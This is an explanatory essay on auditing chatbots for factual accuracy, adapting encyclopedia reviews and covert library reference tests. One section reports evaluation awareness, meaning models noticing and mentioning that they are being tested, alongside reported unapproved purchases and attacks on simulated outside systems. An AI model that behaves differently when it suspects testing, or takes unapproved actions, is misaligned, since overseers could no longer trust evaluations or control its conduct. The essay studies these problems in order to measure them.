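# Auditing Language Models as Reference Sources with Methods from Encyclopedia and Library Testing

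## What it means to audit a reference source, and what is different about a language model

A reference source is anything people consult for a specific fact or a short explanation, such as an encyclopedia, a library's reference desk, or now a chatbot. An audit is a planned measurement of the source's accuracy by someone outside the team that produces it. Before AI, auditors worked on encyclopedias, whose entries are the same for every reader until an editor revises them, and reference desks, where a librarian works out an answer for the person who asks. A chatbot fits neither description well. It runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text word by word.

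Many people already use chatbots to look things up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots and six in ten read the AI-written summaries above search results. Searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, reported by 42 percent of all adults, including those who don't use them (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Across six countries, the share of people who ask AI factual questions every week rose from 6 to 11 percent in a year, according to *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025).

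OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a much higher figure. Its product lead, Adam Fry, said that ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached about a fifth of Google's volume and its active users had reached 1.2 billion, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. The one-fifth figure is uncertain. OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and outside traffic data differ, as Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*. The company also has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026).

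### The entry and the desk

Encyclopedias were expensive for families, and publishers often sold them through travelling agents, so librarians began by advising buyers. In January 1930 the American Library Association started the quarterly *Subscription Books Bulletin*, which its own committee compiled. The quarterly merged with the review magazine *Booklist* in 1956. Half a century later, *Reference Books Bulletin* in *Booklist* still carried a review of the printed Britannica (Bibel and Yusko, 2009).

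Reviewers judged encyclopedias by sampling articles because nobody could check a whole encyclopedia. The fifteenth edition of Britannica had 43 million words, and Wolfe, in *Essays, New & Selected*, doubted that anyone alive was competent to assess it. According to a description on AbeBooks, the library scholar Kenneth Kister's guide for buyers included a "Report Card" that graded sample articles from A to F on coverage, accuracy, recency and clarity. For a 1994 comparison of three large encyclopedias, he picked ten articles, including those on Galileo, heart disease and IQ.

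Harvey Einbinder, a consulting physicist, looked for faults instead. He began after noticing that the 1958 Britannica still said that Galileo dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a story that the scholar Lane Cooper had shown in 1935 to be fiction. Einbinder's book *The Myth of the Britannica* (1964) lists 666 articles in the 1963 edition that the editors had carried over from editions of 1875 to 1911. He also found a claim that camels store water in their humps, and a life of Franklin Roosevelt that stopped after the first term. Irving Kristol, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, thought that Einbinder had proved his case.

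When Einbinder first published his criticisms as magazine articles, the chairman of Britannica's board, Robert Hutchins, replied that they disparaged "only 90 out of Britannica's 42,000 articles", according to the Kirkus Reviews notice of Einbinder's book. But 90 in 42,000 is not an error rate, because the 42,000 include every article that Einbinder never examined. His list doesn't provide an error rate either, since he did not draw his articles as a sample. Measuring one requires checking a known number of articles, chosen without regard to whether they look bad, and counting the faulty ones. Later comparisons came closer to this. The most famous is the comparison of Britannica and Wikipedia that *Nature* published in December 2005, which Encyclopædia Britannica attacked in *Fatally Flawed* (2006).

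A reference desk has no book for an auditor to inspect. William Child of Columbia's library defined reference work in 1891 as answering questions, explaining the catalogue and "doing anything and everything in his power" to help readers use the collection. At a conference whose papers are collected in *Evaluation of Public Services and Public Services Personnel* (Allen, 1991), James Rettig, a university librarian, said that this definition was still valid and that reference was the hardest library service to evaluate.

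In 1967 Terence Crowley first applied the unobtrusive test to library reference. In this test, a proxy poses as an ordinary user and asks the staff a question, and the researcher judges the response. The staff do not know they are being tested, so they presumably behave as usual. Thomas Childers, writing in Allen's volume, drew on more than sixty such studies. Most rated 50 to 60 percent of answers acceptable, a finding that librarians came to call the 55 percent rule. Proxies in the early studies mostly telephoned, so they heard the answer but did not see how the librarian had reached it. Childers likened the desk in those studies to a "black box".

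### How a language model produces an answer

Whatever a language model has absorbed about Galileo is spread through its weights, typically billions of numbers, rather than kept in an entry that a reader can open. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next in the training texts. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it.

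The program writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, it takes in all the text so far, including the company's standing instructions, the conversation and the user's question. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. Many products generate a long stretch of working text this way before the answer that the user reads.

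The pick is usually partly random. If s is a token's score, its probability is

p = exp(s/T) / (the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens),

where T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the pick is. Suppose that a user asks for the year of the Battle of Culloden and, treating each year as one token, the model gives 1746 (the right year) a probability of 70 percent and 1745 a probability of 20 percent, with the last 10 percent spread thinly over other years. Of ten people who ask, about seven get the right date. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results, which lifts 1746 to about 92 percent. Near zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token. That makes the answers uniform but does nothing for their truth: had the model favoured 1745, everyone would now get the wrong year.

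Two runs can differ even at temperature zero, because computers that process many users' requests together may round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token early on can change the rest of the answer. Bigger differences usually come from the input text, which varies with how the user words the question, what they discussed earlier in the conversation, and any notes they have let the product store from past conversations.

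Retrieval adds documents to that text. The product runs a search, often on the web, and adds passages from the results to the text before the model generates its answer, usually with links. The answer can then cover yesterday's events, and the links give the reader something to check. Retrieval also adds new sources of error, because the search may return a poor page or the model may misstate a good one. The links resemble a librarian's referral to another source, though many people do not follow them. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of respondents use chatbots for news, and only 4 percent said they always or often click through to the original story, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

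Without retrieval, a language model's answers depend entirely on its training texts, which end at a date called the training cutoff. An answer about a later election will be out of date, a guess, or at best a statement that the model has no information. A model version is one release, with its own weights and cutoff. Companies replace versions every few months, sometimes faster, and often keep the same product name.

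Audit results can go out of date when the model behind a product changes. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers. All four product names are still in use, but the models behind them have changed, so the figure describes the 2025 versions and may not hold for the current ones. Einbinder wanted Britannica to date its articles as well as sign them. An audit likewise needs to record at least the date of each answer, the model version and whether retrieval was on.

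### Between the entry and the desk

A chatbot's answer resembles an encyclopedia entry. It is finished, impersonal prose that an auditor can save, divide into claims (single statements that a reviewer can check one at a time) and give to a specialist. But like a reference librarian, the chatbot produces its answer on request, for one person who has asked a question in their own words. The methods for testing encyclopedias and the methods for testing library reference desks therefore each apply only in part.

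When Einbinder reviewed Britannica, he found the story of Galileo at the Leaning Tower, an error that every reader of that edition would see and that the editors could delete. A specialist who finds the same error in a saved chatbot answer knows only that one user saw it. Other users may never see it, or one in five may, and the only way to learn how often it occurs is to ask the question many times. The chatbot also has no page for an editor to correct.

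The library tester's method is better suited to answers that vary, since librarians respond differently and the testers put their questions to many desks. But a model differs from a staff of librarians in ways that matter for an audit. One librarian's mistaken belief about Culloden harms only the people who ask that librarian, whereas a fault in a model version reaches everyone who uses that version in the same week. A librarian generally reads the answer from a book and can name it, but a model without retrieval works from no particular book and may generate a nonexistent reference when asked for a source. An auditor can also ask far more questions than Crowley could, because a script can put a thousand to a chatbot overnight, while a proxy who telephoned the same desk all day would soon have revealed the test.

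AI-written encyclopedias are the exception, because they publish a fixed text. The best-known is Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers cannot edit them, but registered users may suggest changes, which Grok reviews, as Annamari Dezső explains in *Elon Musk's latest move*. By mid-January 2026 the site held more than six million articles. Two reviewers who open the same article on the same day read the same words, so they can do what Kister and Einbinder did and either draw a sample or look for faults. *The Guardian* asked Richard Evans, a historian of the Third Reich, to test Grokipedia. In the entry on Albert Speer he found falsehoods that Speer himself had spread and that a 2017 biography had already corrected, much as Einbinder had found with Galileo.

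Two things still complicate an audit of Grokipedia. First, Grok revises the articles, so a reviewer has to save a dated copy. It is less clear how often the articles change. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, counted 185 updates to Wikipedia's article on Donald Trump in the weeks after Grokipedia's launch and one approved change to Grokipedia's, while Dezső, writing later, describes frequent updates. Second, much of Grokipedia's early text came straight from Wikipedia, so a reviewer who compares the two sites may partly be comparing Wikipedia with itself.

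### Validity, reliability and the confidence interval

An audit of any reference source produces a number, and there are standard ways to judge how far to trust it. One is to check its validity, meaning whether the test measures what users encounter. If most users of a chatbot have web search on, an audit with search off measures a product they don't use. Library testing had a validity problem too. The unobtrusive tests mostly used factual questions, but more than two thirds of the questions at academic reference desks were requests for help with finding material on a subject or using reference sources, according to work by Jo Bell Whitlatch that Rettig cites.

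There is also no obvious typical chatbot question. *How2Everything* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT use in which users asked for specific information in 18.3 percent of conversations. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, classes 34.2 percent of ChatGPT requests and 63.3 percent of requests to the search product Perplexity as seeking information. The two ChatGPT figures could both be right, since they rely on different categories and different conversations. An auditor who wants a realistic set of questions therefore has to decide whose questions to imitate.

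A score is reliable if repeating the test would give a similar score. If two teams put the same 200 questions to the same chatbot in the same week and report 81 and 64 percent correct, at least one of the scores is not reliable. If they were testing a printed encyclopedia, the difference would have to come from the reviewers, because the text would be the same. The chatbot scores could also differ because random sampling produced different answers or because the company changed the version between tests.

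A confidence interval puts a range around a score to allow for the luck of the draw in choosing questions. The usual version is the 95 percent interval: if auditors drew fresh samples over and over and computed the range each time, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true score. For a share p of correct answers to n questions, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right has an interval of about 72 to 88 percent. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 77.5 to 82.5 percent. Kister's sample of ten articles is very small by this standard. If eight of the ten had been free of error, the Wilson method, which suits small samples better, would give an interval of 49 to 94 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a good encyclopedia from a mediocre one.

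The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for unrepresentative questions or reviewer mistakes. Questions are also easy to repeat with a language model, which can lead an auditor to overstate the sample size. Asking 100 questions ten times each produces 1,000 answers, but if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, the nine extra rounds add no information about the questions left out of the sample. In that case n is still 100, and the interval is still 72 to 88 percent.

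## Testing a source without its knowledge

Librarians who know they are being graded may search longer and check more carefully than usual, so an auditor who wants to measure everyday service has a reason to hide the test. Crowley hid his in 1967 to find out whether librarians were giving correct information about current events. He drew on *Unobtrusive Measures*, a 1966 book in which Eugene Webb and colleagues collected ways to study people without their noticing. *Scouting the perimeters of unobtrusive study of reference* (Childers, 1991) lists similar methods used outside libraries, including secret checks on the advice of the US tax service and on what police tell callers. In another such test, in 1990, the father of a Lockerbie bombing victim took a dummy bomb through an airport checkpoint.

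### The procedure

Most of the work in an unobtrusive test is preparation. F. W. Lancaster, Cheryl Elzy and Alan Nourie describe theirs in Allen. They tested the library of Illinois State University, where the librarians had insisted for years that they gave great service, but the researchers doubted it.

They began with several hundred questions from textbooks, earlier studies and their own experience, and kept 58. They knew the answer to each one and had confirmed that it was in the library's own holdings, so a failure would reflect on the staff and not on the collection.

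Deciding in advance which answers to accept can be hard even when the question is simple. Childers imagines a user who asks for the post office's abbreviation for Alaska. The testers must decide whether the librarian has to specify two capitals with no space or punctuation, or whether "a, k" is enough. Childers recommends grading leniently because the test grades people, but admits that this makes the service look better than it would to a user.

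Next the team hired twenty undergraduates as proxies. The researchers explained the study at a group session, then met each student alone for final instructions. They asked the students to keep the study secret until it was over. They also withheld the answers, so a student could not steer the librarian or react to a mistake. Each student used the duty schedule and nameplates to find a particular librarian, then asked the question as if it were their own. Afterward the student filled in an eight-page form with the time, the answer, the source down to its volume and page, and 28 ratings of the librarian's manner. The team recorded 190 encounters.

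The researchers score the answers themselves because a proxy's satisfaction does not reliably indicate accuracy. In a 1987 study by Patsy Hansel that Childers cites, the library answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, but the proxies were satisfied 90 percent of the time and ready to recommend the library 97 percent of the time. Chatbot users have the same difficulty judging accuracy, since an answer can read smoothly even when it gives a wrong date.

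The short factual questions in most of these tests have practical advantages. Every proxy can ask such a question in much the same words, the librarian rarely needs to ask what it means, and two scorers will usually agree on the answer. Childers thought that researchers had made the tests more reliable but less valid by relying on these questions.

### Where the 55 percent came from

Crowley and Childers published their two studies together in 1971. The libraries in Crowley's study answered 36 percent of the questions correctly, and those in Childers's study answered 54 percent. Crowley had included questions on current events, which required up-to-date sources. Over the next two decades, other researchers used the method in university, law and medical libraries. Libraries usually scored 50 to 60 percent. As Childers had found, scores were higher when researchers gave credit for sending the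 user elsewhere, and they reached as much as 75 percent. Individual libraries and librarians scored anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

The rule got its name from an article that Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in *Library Journal* in 1986. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes their study. They chose 26 libraries in the West, South and Midwest of the United States, one public and one academic in each city. All 26 took part in the federal programme that places government publications in libraries, so all should have held the sources needed to answer the questions. Hernon and McClure wrote 15 questions, each asking for a fact or for details of a publication. At every library, graduate students from Arizona and Oklahoma put seven questions to reference librarians and eight to government documents librarians. Over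 four months, the students asked questions 390 times, and staff answered correctly 241 times, or 62 percent.

Whitlatch's *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services* breaks down the 149 failures. In 96 cases the librarian supplied wrong information, in 30 the librarian didn't know and suggested nowhere else to look, and in 23 the librarian wrongly said that the library did not own a source. A quarter of all inquiries therefore ended with wrong information. By contrast, Childers reviewed the whole body of studies and reported that relatively few answers were wrong and that librarians mostly failed by turning the question away. Either these libraries or the questions were unusual. It matters which kind of failure is typical, because a user who hears "don't know" can still ask somebody else.

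The interview and search took three to five minutes on average, whatever the question, and librarians referred the user elsewhere in only 17 percent of cases. The documents librarians scored 65 percent and the reference librarians 59, but this gap may not reflect expertise. The two groups answered different questions, and with each group asked about 200 times, two equally good groups would differ by at least this much about one time in five by chance. Tewell adds that the students had to guess who the reference librarian was, so they may have tested some support staff by mistake.

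Hernon and McClure's own result was 62 percent. They considered it alongside earlier studies, their own and other people's, with results between 50 and 62 percent, and stated as a rule that librarians answer about 55 percent of factual and bibliographic questions correctly. Crowley's 36 percent falls well outside that range. The studies behind the rule also differed in their questions, libraries and scoring, so their middle value is not an estimate of how often American librarians are right. Andrew Hubbertz later argued that the testers' choice of questions produced the middling scores.

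The rule also changed meaning as people repeated it. In *Alternatives to Deception*, a post on a Princeton librarian's blog, a commenter who had studied the rule at library school takes it to mean that only 55 percent of encounters satisfy the user. Hernon and McClure had measured accuracy, not satisfaction, and Hansel's proxies show that the two can differ widely.

### Does secrecy change the score?

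Testers assumed for fifteen years that secrecy mattered before Weech and Goldhor (1982) checked the assumption in *Obtrusive versus Unobtrusive Evaluation of Reference Service in Five Illinois Public Libraries*. They put the same questions to library staff openly and in secret, and the staff answered a larger share correctly when they knew about the test. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a gap that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if secrecy had no effect. Childers says the difference was not large, and *The Effectiveness of an Information Desk* describes it as slight.

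In Benham and Powell's two studies, the librarians knew about the test and still scored in the 55 percent range, which is typical of other researchers' secret tests. This does not show that secrecy has no effect, because the questions may have been harder, or the same librarians might have scored 50 percent in secret. Weech and Goldhor's comparison is better evidence because it held the questions constant, although it was a pilot study in only five libraries.

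Benham and Powell's result is evidence against the suspicion that librarians scored badly in the secret tests because they weren't trying. The librarians in their study had every reason to try and still failed on nearly half the questions. Secrecy probably lowers a score by a few points, far too few to explain the 55 percent rule.

### The objection to deceiving staff

*Alternatives to Deception* rejects covert testing on principle: "Fraud is fraud." It holds that lying to librarians could be excused only if the purpose were vital and there were no other way to achieve it, and that an article about reference accuracy does not qualify. The post also cites Bruce Jensen, who argued in 2004 that fake questions in libraries' online chat services wasted librarians' time when researchers could study transcripts of real chats. Jensen accepted deception at the physical desk, where no transcript exists,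 as necessary for seeing the service from the user's side.

Childers wonders whether the shock of the findings justified the time the tests took. He also reports the usual reply to complaints about such tests, which is that paid professionals who serve the public give up some privacy while doing so. The reply is reasonable on privacy, since employers and researchers watch people at work in many ways. It does not really answer the complaint about lying, and it is weaker when a test singles out individuals, as the one at Illinois State did. The researchers there scored each librarian but named nobody when they presented the results to the staff.

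The small difference Weech and Goldhor found also strengthens the objectors' case. If telling the staff about a test raises the score by only a few points, a test without deception gives nearly the same information. Susan Moysa, whose work the Princeton post recommends, described a library that observed its reference staff openly and involved them in designing the assessment. She concluded from earlier research that people behave more normally when they are observed for a long time.

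With a chatbot, most of this falls away. The auditor deceives no employee and takes up nobody's working day.

### Testing the product that people use

Most people use a company's language model through an app or a website. Programmers use the developer interface, often called an API, through which a script sends text to the model and gets the answer back. The API suits auditors because they can ask thousands of questions cheaply and usually choose the model version. But the app adds the company's standing instructions to the user's question and may add search results, notes from past conversations and the user's rough location, so the text that reaches the model can be quite different from what an auditor sends through the API.

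OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the technical report issued with that model in September 2026, shows how much standing instructions can affect a model's behavior. OpenAI tested its models in simulated office software and counted bad outcomes, such as unapproved purchases. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced them in 18.8 percent of tests. The rate fell to 8.0 percent when OpenAI added the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to ask for approval. The same instructions lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. These tests concern conduct rather than facts. Still, an auditor who uses the developer interface, which lacks the default instructions, can't know in advance how much their absence matters.

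An audit of what the public gets should therefore go through the app, even though this is slower. Companies often forbid scripts there, so the auditor may again need human proxies to type the questions and save the answers. It takes less work to put all the questions through the developer interface and only a random few hundred through the app as well. If the two sets of scores agree on those questions, the auditor can use the full developer interface results to represent the app too.

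Memory is the setting most likely to spoil a test without anyone noticing. If the app stores notes on its users and a proxy asks forty factual questions from one account, question forty-one may reach the model with a note that this user keeps quizzing it. A fresh account for each proxy and a new conversation for each question prevent this. But regular users have months of history, so an audit that uses only new accounts measures the answers newcomers get. Repeating some of the questions from well-used accounts would show whether history affects the answers.

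Both the correct answer and the chatbot's answer can depend on location. For example, Mother's Day falls in March in Britain and in May in the United States. The auditor has to specify a country in the answer key and should use proxies located there, since the app may search local pages. The auditor should also record whether the account is free or paid, because the company may give paying users a different model.

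A question's wording can also reveal that it is a test. "In what year did the Battle of Culloden take place? Answer with the year only" is plainly an exam question, whereas someone settling an argument would type "when was culloden". Library proxies practised sounding natural so that librarians wouldn't notice the test. A chatbot auditor also has to consider the company running the chatbot, which can see the traffic. Forty unrelated questions in ten minutes from a university's network look like a test, and a company that notices could give those accounts special treatment.

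### Can a model recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually estimate it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its working text. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so. A few months later, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo did not treat the good result as much evidence.

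Some of the rates OpenAI gives for its 2026 models come from Apollo, which staged scenarios to tempt the models into deception or sabotage. Others come from OpenAI's replays of coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models.

| Setting | Model | Runs whose working text showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
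| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 2026. One of the card's main findings, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later Astra models to always recognise a test unless OpenAI changes course. This prediction goes further than the figures for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of evaluation awareness ranged from about a tenth to a half depending on the setting.

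The rates could be too low, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its working text. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models with no working text. The rates also come from long, elaborate tasks, in which a fake company or a poorly imitated tool can give the test away. A one-line question about Culloden offers far fewer clues, because a schoolchild might send the same words. Reference auditors may therefore find it easier to hide a test than safety researchers do.

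### Does awareness change the facts?

There is some evidence on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-6 Astra drew 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model's working text mentioned a test, the reduction was 57 percent. If Astra had behaved better only because it recognised the replays, the reduction should have been smaller on those tasks. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked simulated outside systems, but the institute could not tell how far the model's suspicion that the setting was fake had influenced what it did.

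None of these measurements compares a model's factual accuracy with and without awareness of being tested. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for factual errors, but it reports no awareness rate for that test.

Awareness of a test could well have little effect on factual answers. Unlike a librarian who tries harder, a model without retrieval that favours 1745 over 1746 cannot consult another book. A model with web search is more like the librarian because it can run extra searches. Awareness might also affect abstention. Exams usually reward guessing, so a model might guess on a test question but admit uncertainty to an ordinary user. The score would then be a misleading guide to ordinary use, even if the model had the same information both times.

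Weech and Goldhor's design would answer the question, and it is much easier to carry out on a chatbot. The auditor puts the same questions to the same model version twice, once with an added sentence saying that this is an accuracy test and once with a neutral sentence of similar length. The neutral sentence is necessary because any extra text can alter an answer. If about 80 percent of the answers are correct each time, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is roughly

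1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n),

where n is the number of questions. With 30 questions the margin is 20 percentage points, which would hide any plausible effect. With 1,400 it is 3 points. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, so the real margin should usually be smaller, because a hard question tends to be hard both times.

### Replaying real questions

A test is hardest to detect when it uses questions that real people have already asked. For a 1984 study in California, researchers drew a random sample of the questions that local libraries had referred to the state's top reference service and sent them, with the answers, to a national panel of experts. Childers, who worked on the study, thought its great advantage was that nobody had picked the questions. Its drawbacks were that researchers had to assemble a panel and that the experts were likely to disagree, especially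 about ambiguous questions. Other researchers later judged transcripts of library chats.

The California experts judged answers that librarians had already given. With a language model, an auditor can also have a new version answer the old question. The auditor takes a stored conversation, removes names and other identifying details, and gives the new version everything before the chatbot's last answer. The new version then generates its own answer, which a reviewer judges. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of the coding tasks this way. It also tests factual accuracy on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported an error.

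OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in those conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company warns that the error rates do not measure accuracy in everyday use, because it chose conversations in which a model had already made a mistake. Choosing conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Answers vary between runs, so even the model that made the original mistake would sometimes avoid it on a second try. A fair comparison therefore requires new answers from both models, preferably on a random sample of conversations rather than known failures.

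A model can sometimes recognize a replay as a test, too. GPT-6 Astra's working text showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed coding tasks, although real employees had written the requests. It may have noticed that another model was imitating the tools. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the genuine session from each pair, the judge chose the Astra replay 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation. Replaying a plain factual question requires no imitation tools, but the delay can change the result. "Who won last night?" has a different answer a month later, and a live web search will find pages that did not exist when the user asked.

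The main problem is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a rare disease, a small town and an occupation may be enough to identify them even after their names are deleted. The users also never agreed to let a panel of reviewers read their questions. In the library tests, the secrecy burdened the staff, and Childers could at least reply that they were paid professionals doing a public job. That defence does not cover chatbot users, who are private individuals.

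The logs also belong to the company, so an outsider can replay them only with its permission, and the company could choose which conversations to hand over. Auditors who want to stay independent can ask volunteers to donate their conversations or use ones that people have posted publicly. Both sources leave out many of the questions people would rather keep private.

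## How the choice of questions sets the score

Few auditors can get real conversations, so most write their own questions, and the score depends heavily on which ones they keep. Andrew Hubbertz argued in 2005 that the 55 percent rule was largely a product of such choices. According to *Alternatives to Deception*, he found that library testers left out the questions that almost every librarian answers and those that almost none do. Librarians were divided on the remaining questions, and a test made of such questions will give a score somewhere near the middle.

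### Why testers prefer middling questions

There is a respectable reason to leave out the easy and the impossible. Suppose that a share p of librarians can answer a question. The chance that two librarians picked at random do differently on it, one right and one wrong, is

2p(1 − p).

Half of all pairs differ when p is 50 percent, but fewer than one in ten do when p is 95 percent. A tester comparing libraries can ask only a few dozen questions before the staff grow suspicious, and would waste most of them by choosing questions that nearly every library can answer.

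Hubbertz thought that unobtrusive tests could compare libraries, or ways of organising the service within one library, if everyone was asked the same questions and there were enough of them. Many testers had not asked everyone the same questions. Hernon and McClure, for example, gave reference librarians and documents librarians different ones. Hubbertz judged the published results "for practical purposes, nearly worthless". He also showed how a tester could raise a library's score just by redesigning the test.

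The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. If a source's accuracy on questions of type i is aᵢ, and those questions make up a share wᵢ of the total, its overall accuracy is

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. Take an imaginary library whose staff answer 98 percent of easy questions correctly, 55 percent of medium ones and 5 percent of hard ones. Its score depends on the mix:

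| Mix of questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users ask | 85% | 12% | 3% | 90% |
| A harder mix | 60% | 30% | 10% | 76% |
| Medium questions only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 55% |

In the top row, the easy questions contribute 83.3 points, the medium ones 6.6 and the hard ones 0.15. The staff are equally good in all three rows, so a newspaper that reported the bottom row as "library wrong almost half the time" would be describing the mix of questions in the test, not the quality of the staff.

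The choice of questions can even change which source ranks higher. A second hypothetical library answers 92 percent of easy questions correctly, 65 percent of medium ones and 5 percent of hard ones. It beats the first library by ten points on medium questions alone. On the mix that users bring, it scores 86 percent, four points below the first, because it misses more of the easy questions that make up most of that mix. A test made up of medium questions ranks two sources correctly only if the source that does better on them is not much worse on the rest.

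### What people ask at the desk

How far the 55 percent score lay from ordinary service depends on the share of each type of question that users ask. Whitlatch counted these shares at five academic libraries in Northern California. Librarians handed a questionnaire to every fifth user and filled in a matching one themselves, which gave 257 complete pairs from 397 encounters. Only 11.3 percent of the questions asked for a specific fact, and another 18.0 percent concerned a particular publication. Coursework and research are the main business of a university library, but factual questions for them came to about 7 percent. Childers had roughly estimated that the unobtrusive tests covered an eighth of the range of questions people ask.

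Whitlatch complained that the tests lacked content validity, meaning that they did not fairly sample the material they were supposed to cover. Hernon and McClure replied that this missed the point, because the method was meant to examine only factual and bibliographic questions, and nobody supposed that these stood for everything that happens at a reference desk. They added that researchers using other methods had reached similar results, and they faulted Whitlatch for giving no evidence that the questionnaire data were reliable.

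They were right that their rule had been limited to factual and bibliographic questions from the start, and that the people who quoted it dropped the limit. But their reply doesn't answer Hubbertz's objection, which also applies within factual questions. A tester who leaves out both the facts found in every almanac and those that take an afternoon to find will get a middling score for fact-finding too.

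Whitlatch also disputed Hernon and McClure's view that factual and bibliographic questions are easier than most. The Californian librarians rated factual questions as less routine than the others because they knew the subject less well and had to turn to sources they seldom used. Users' reports were mixed. They found everything they needed for 78.6 percent of factual questions, compared with 62.6 percent of questions about a subject or the use of a source, but they also more often found nothing (10.7 percent compared with 4.1 percent). A fact is usually either found or not found, while a student looking for articles on a subject may find half of what they wanted, so a test restricted to facts cannot record partial help.

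In 2005 Julie Arnold and Neal Kaske published a study of real questions put to the University of Maryland's library chat service. They found 419 questions in 351 transcripts, sorted them by type and checked the answers. The librarians had answered 91.72 percent correctly. Arnold and Kaske noted how far this was from 55 percent and called for research into the discrepancy.

The mix of questions may explain much of this. Questions about the library's policies and procedures made up 41.25 percent, searches for specific items 19.66 percent, questions about whether the library owned something 15.59 percent, directions 6.24 percent and research questions 3.12 percent. Only 14.15 percent were ready reference, the librarians' term for quick factual questions like those in the unobtrusive tests.

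If the Maryland librarians got 55 percent of ready reference questions right, as the rule predicts, they would have needed about 97.8 percent on everything else to reach 91.72 percent overall. That is believable for staff who were mostly explaining their own library's rules and searching its catalogue. Their accuracy on ready reference might also have been much higher than 55 percent, or as low as about 41 percent, since perfect answers to everything else would have brought the overall score only to 85.85 percent. The Maryland study therefore refutes the idea that people who ask a librarian for help get a wrong answer almost half the time, at least at one university, but it doesn't refute the 55 percent rule for tricky factual questions. The Maryland staff also had the web, which the librarians of the 1980s did not.

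### Hard questions for language models

AI developers also select their questions, and they are usually open about it. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single accepted answer. The question writers tested drafts on OpenAI's existing models and mostly kept only questions that at least one of those models got wrong. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, scored about 38 percent. The filter was sensible because a test that every model passes can't measure progress, but it also means that the 38 percent doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT was right.

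This filter is cruder than the one Hubbertz described, because it was aimed at particular models. A question that an OpenAI model got wrong was more likely to enter the set than one that only a competitor's model would have got wrong. Giving every model the same questions, as Hubbertz asked, doesn't fix this. If two models are equally good overall but make different mistakes, the one whose mistakes were used to select the questions will look worse.

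How hard a question is also depends on whether the model can consult sources. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90 percent of SimpleQA correctly. The questions had been hard for a model working from its weights alone, but many became easy once it could look things up. Similarly, a librarian who can't answer a question from memory may find the answer in two minutes with the right almanac.

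In September 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions. They removed duplicates and questions with doubtful answers, and evened out the topics, to make the test more reliable and harder. Two months later Google reported a score of 72.1 percent for its new Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap that wide on the same questions is good evidence that the newer model was more accurate on obscure facts. The scores don't measure how many wrong answers Gemini's users were getting, because that also depends on how often they asked about obscure facts and whether search was on.

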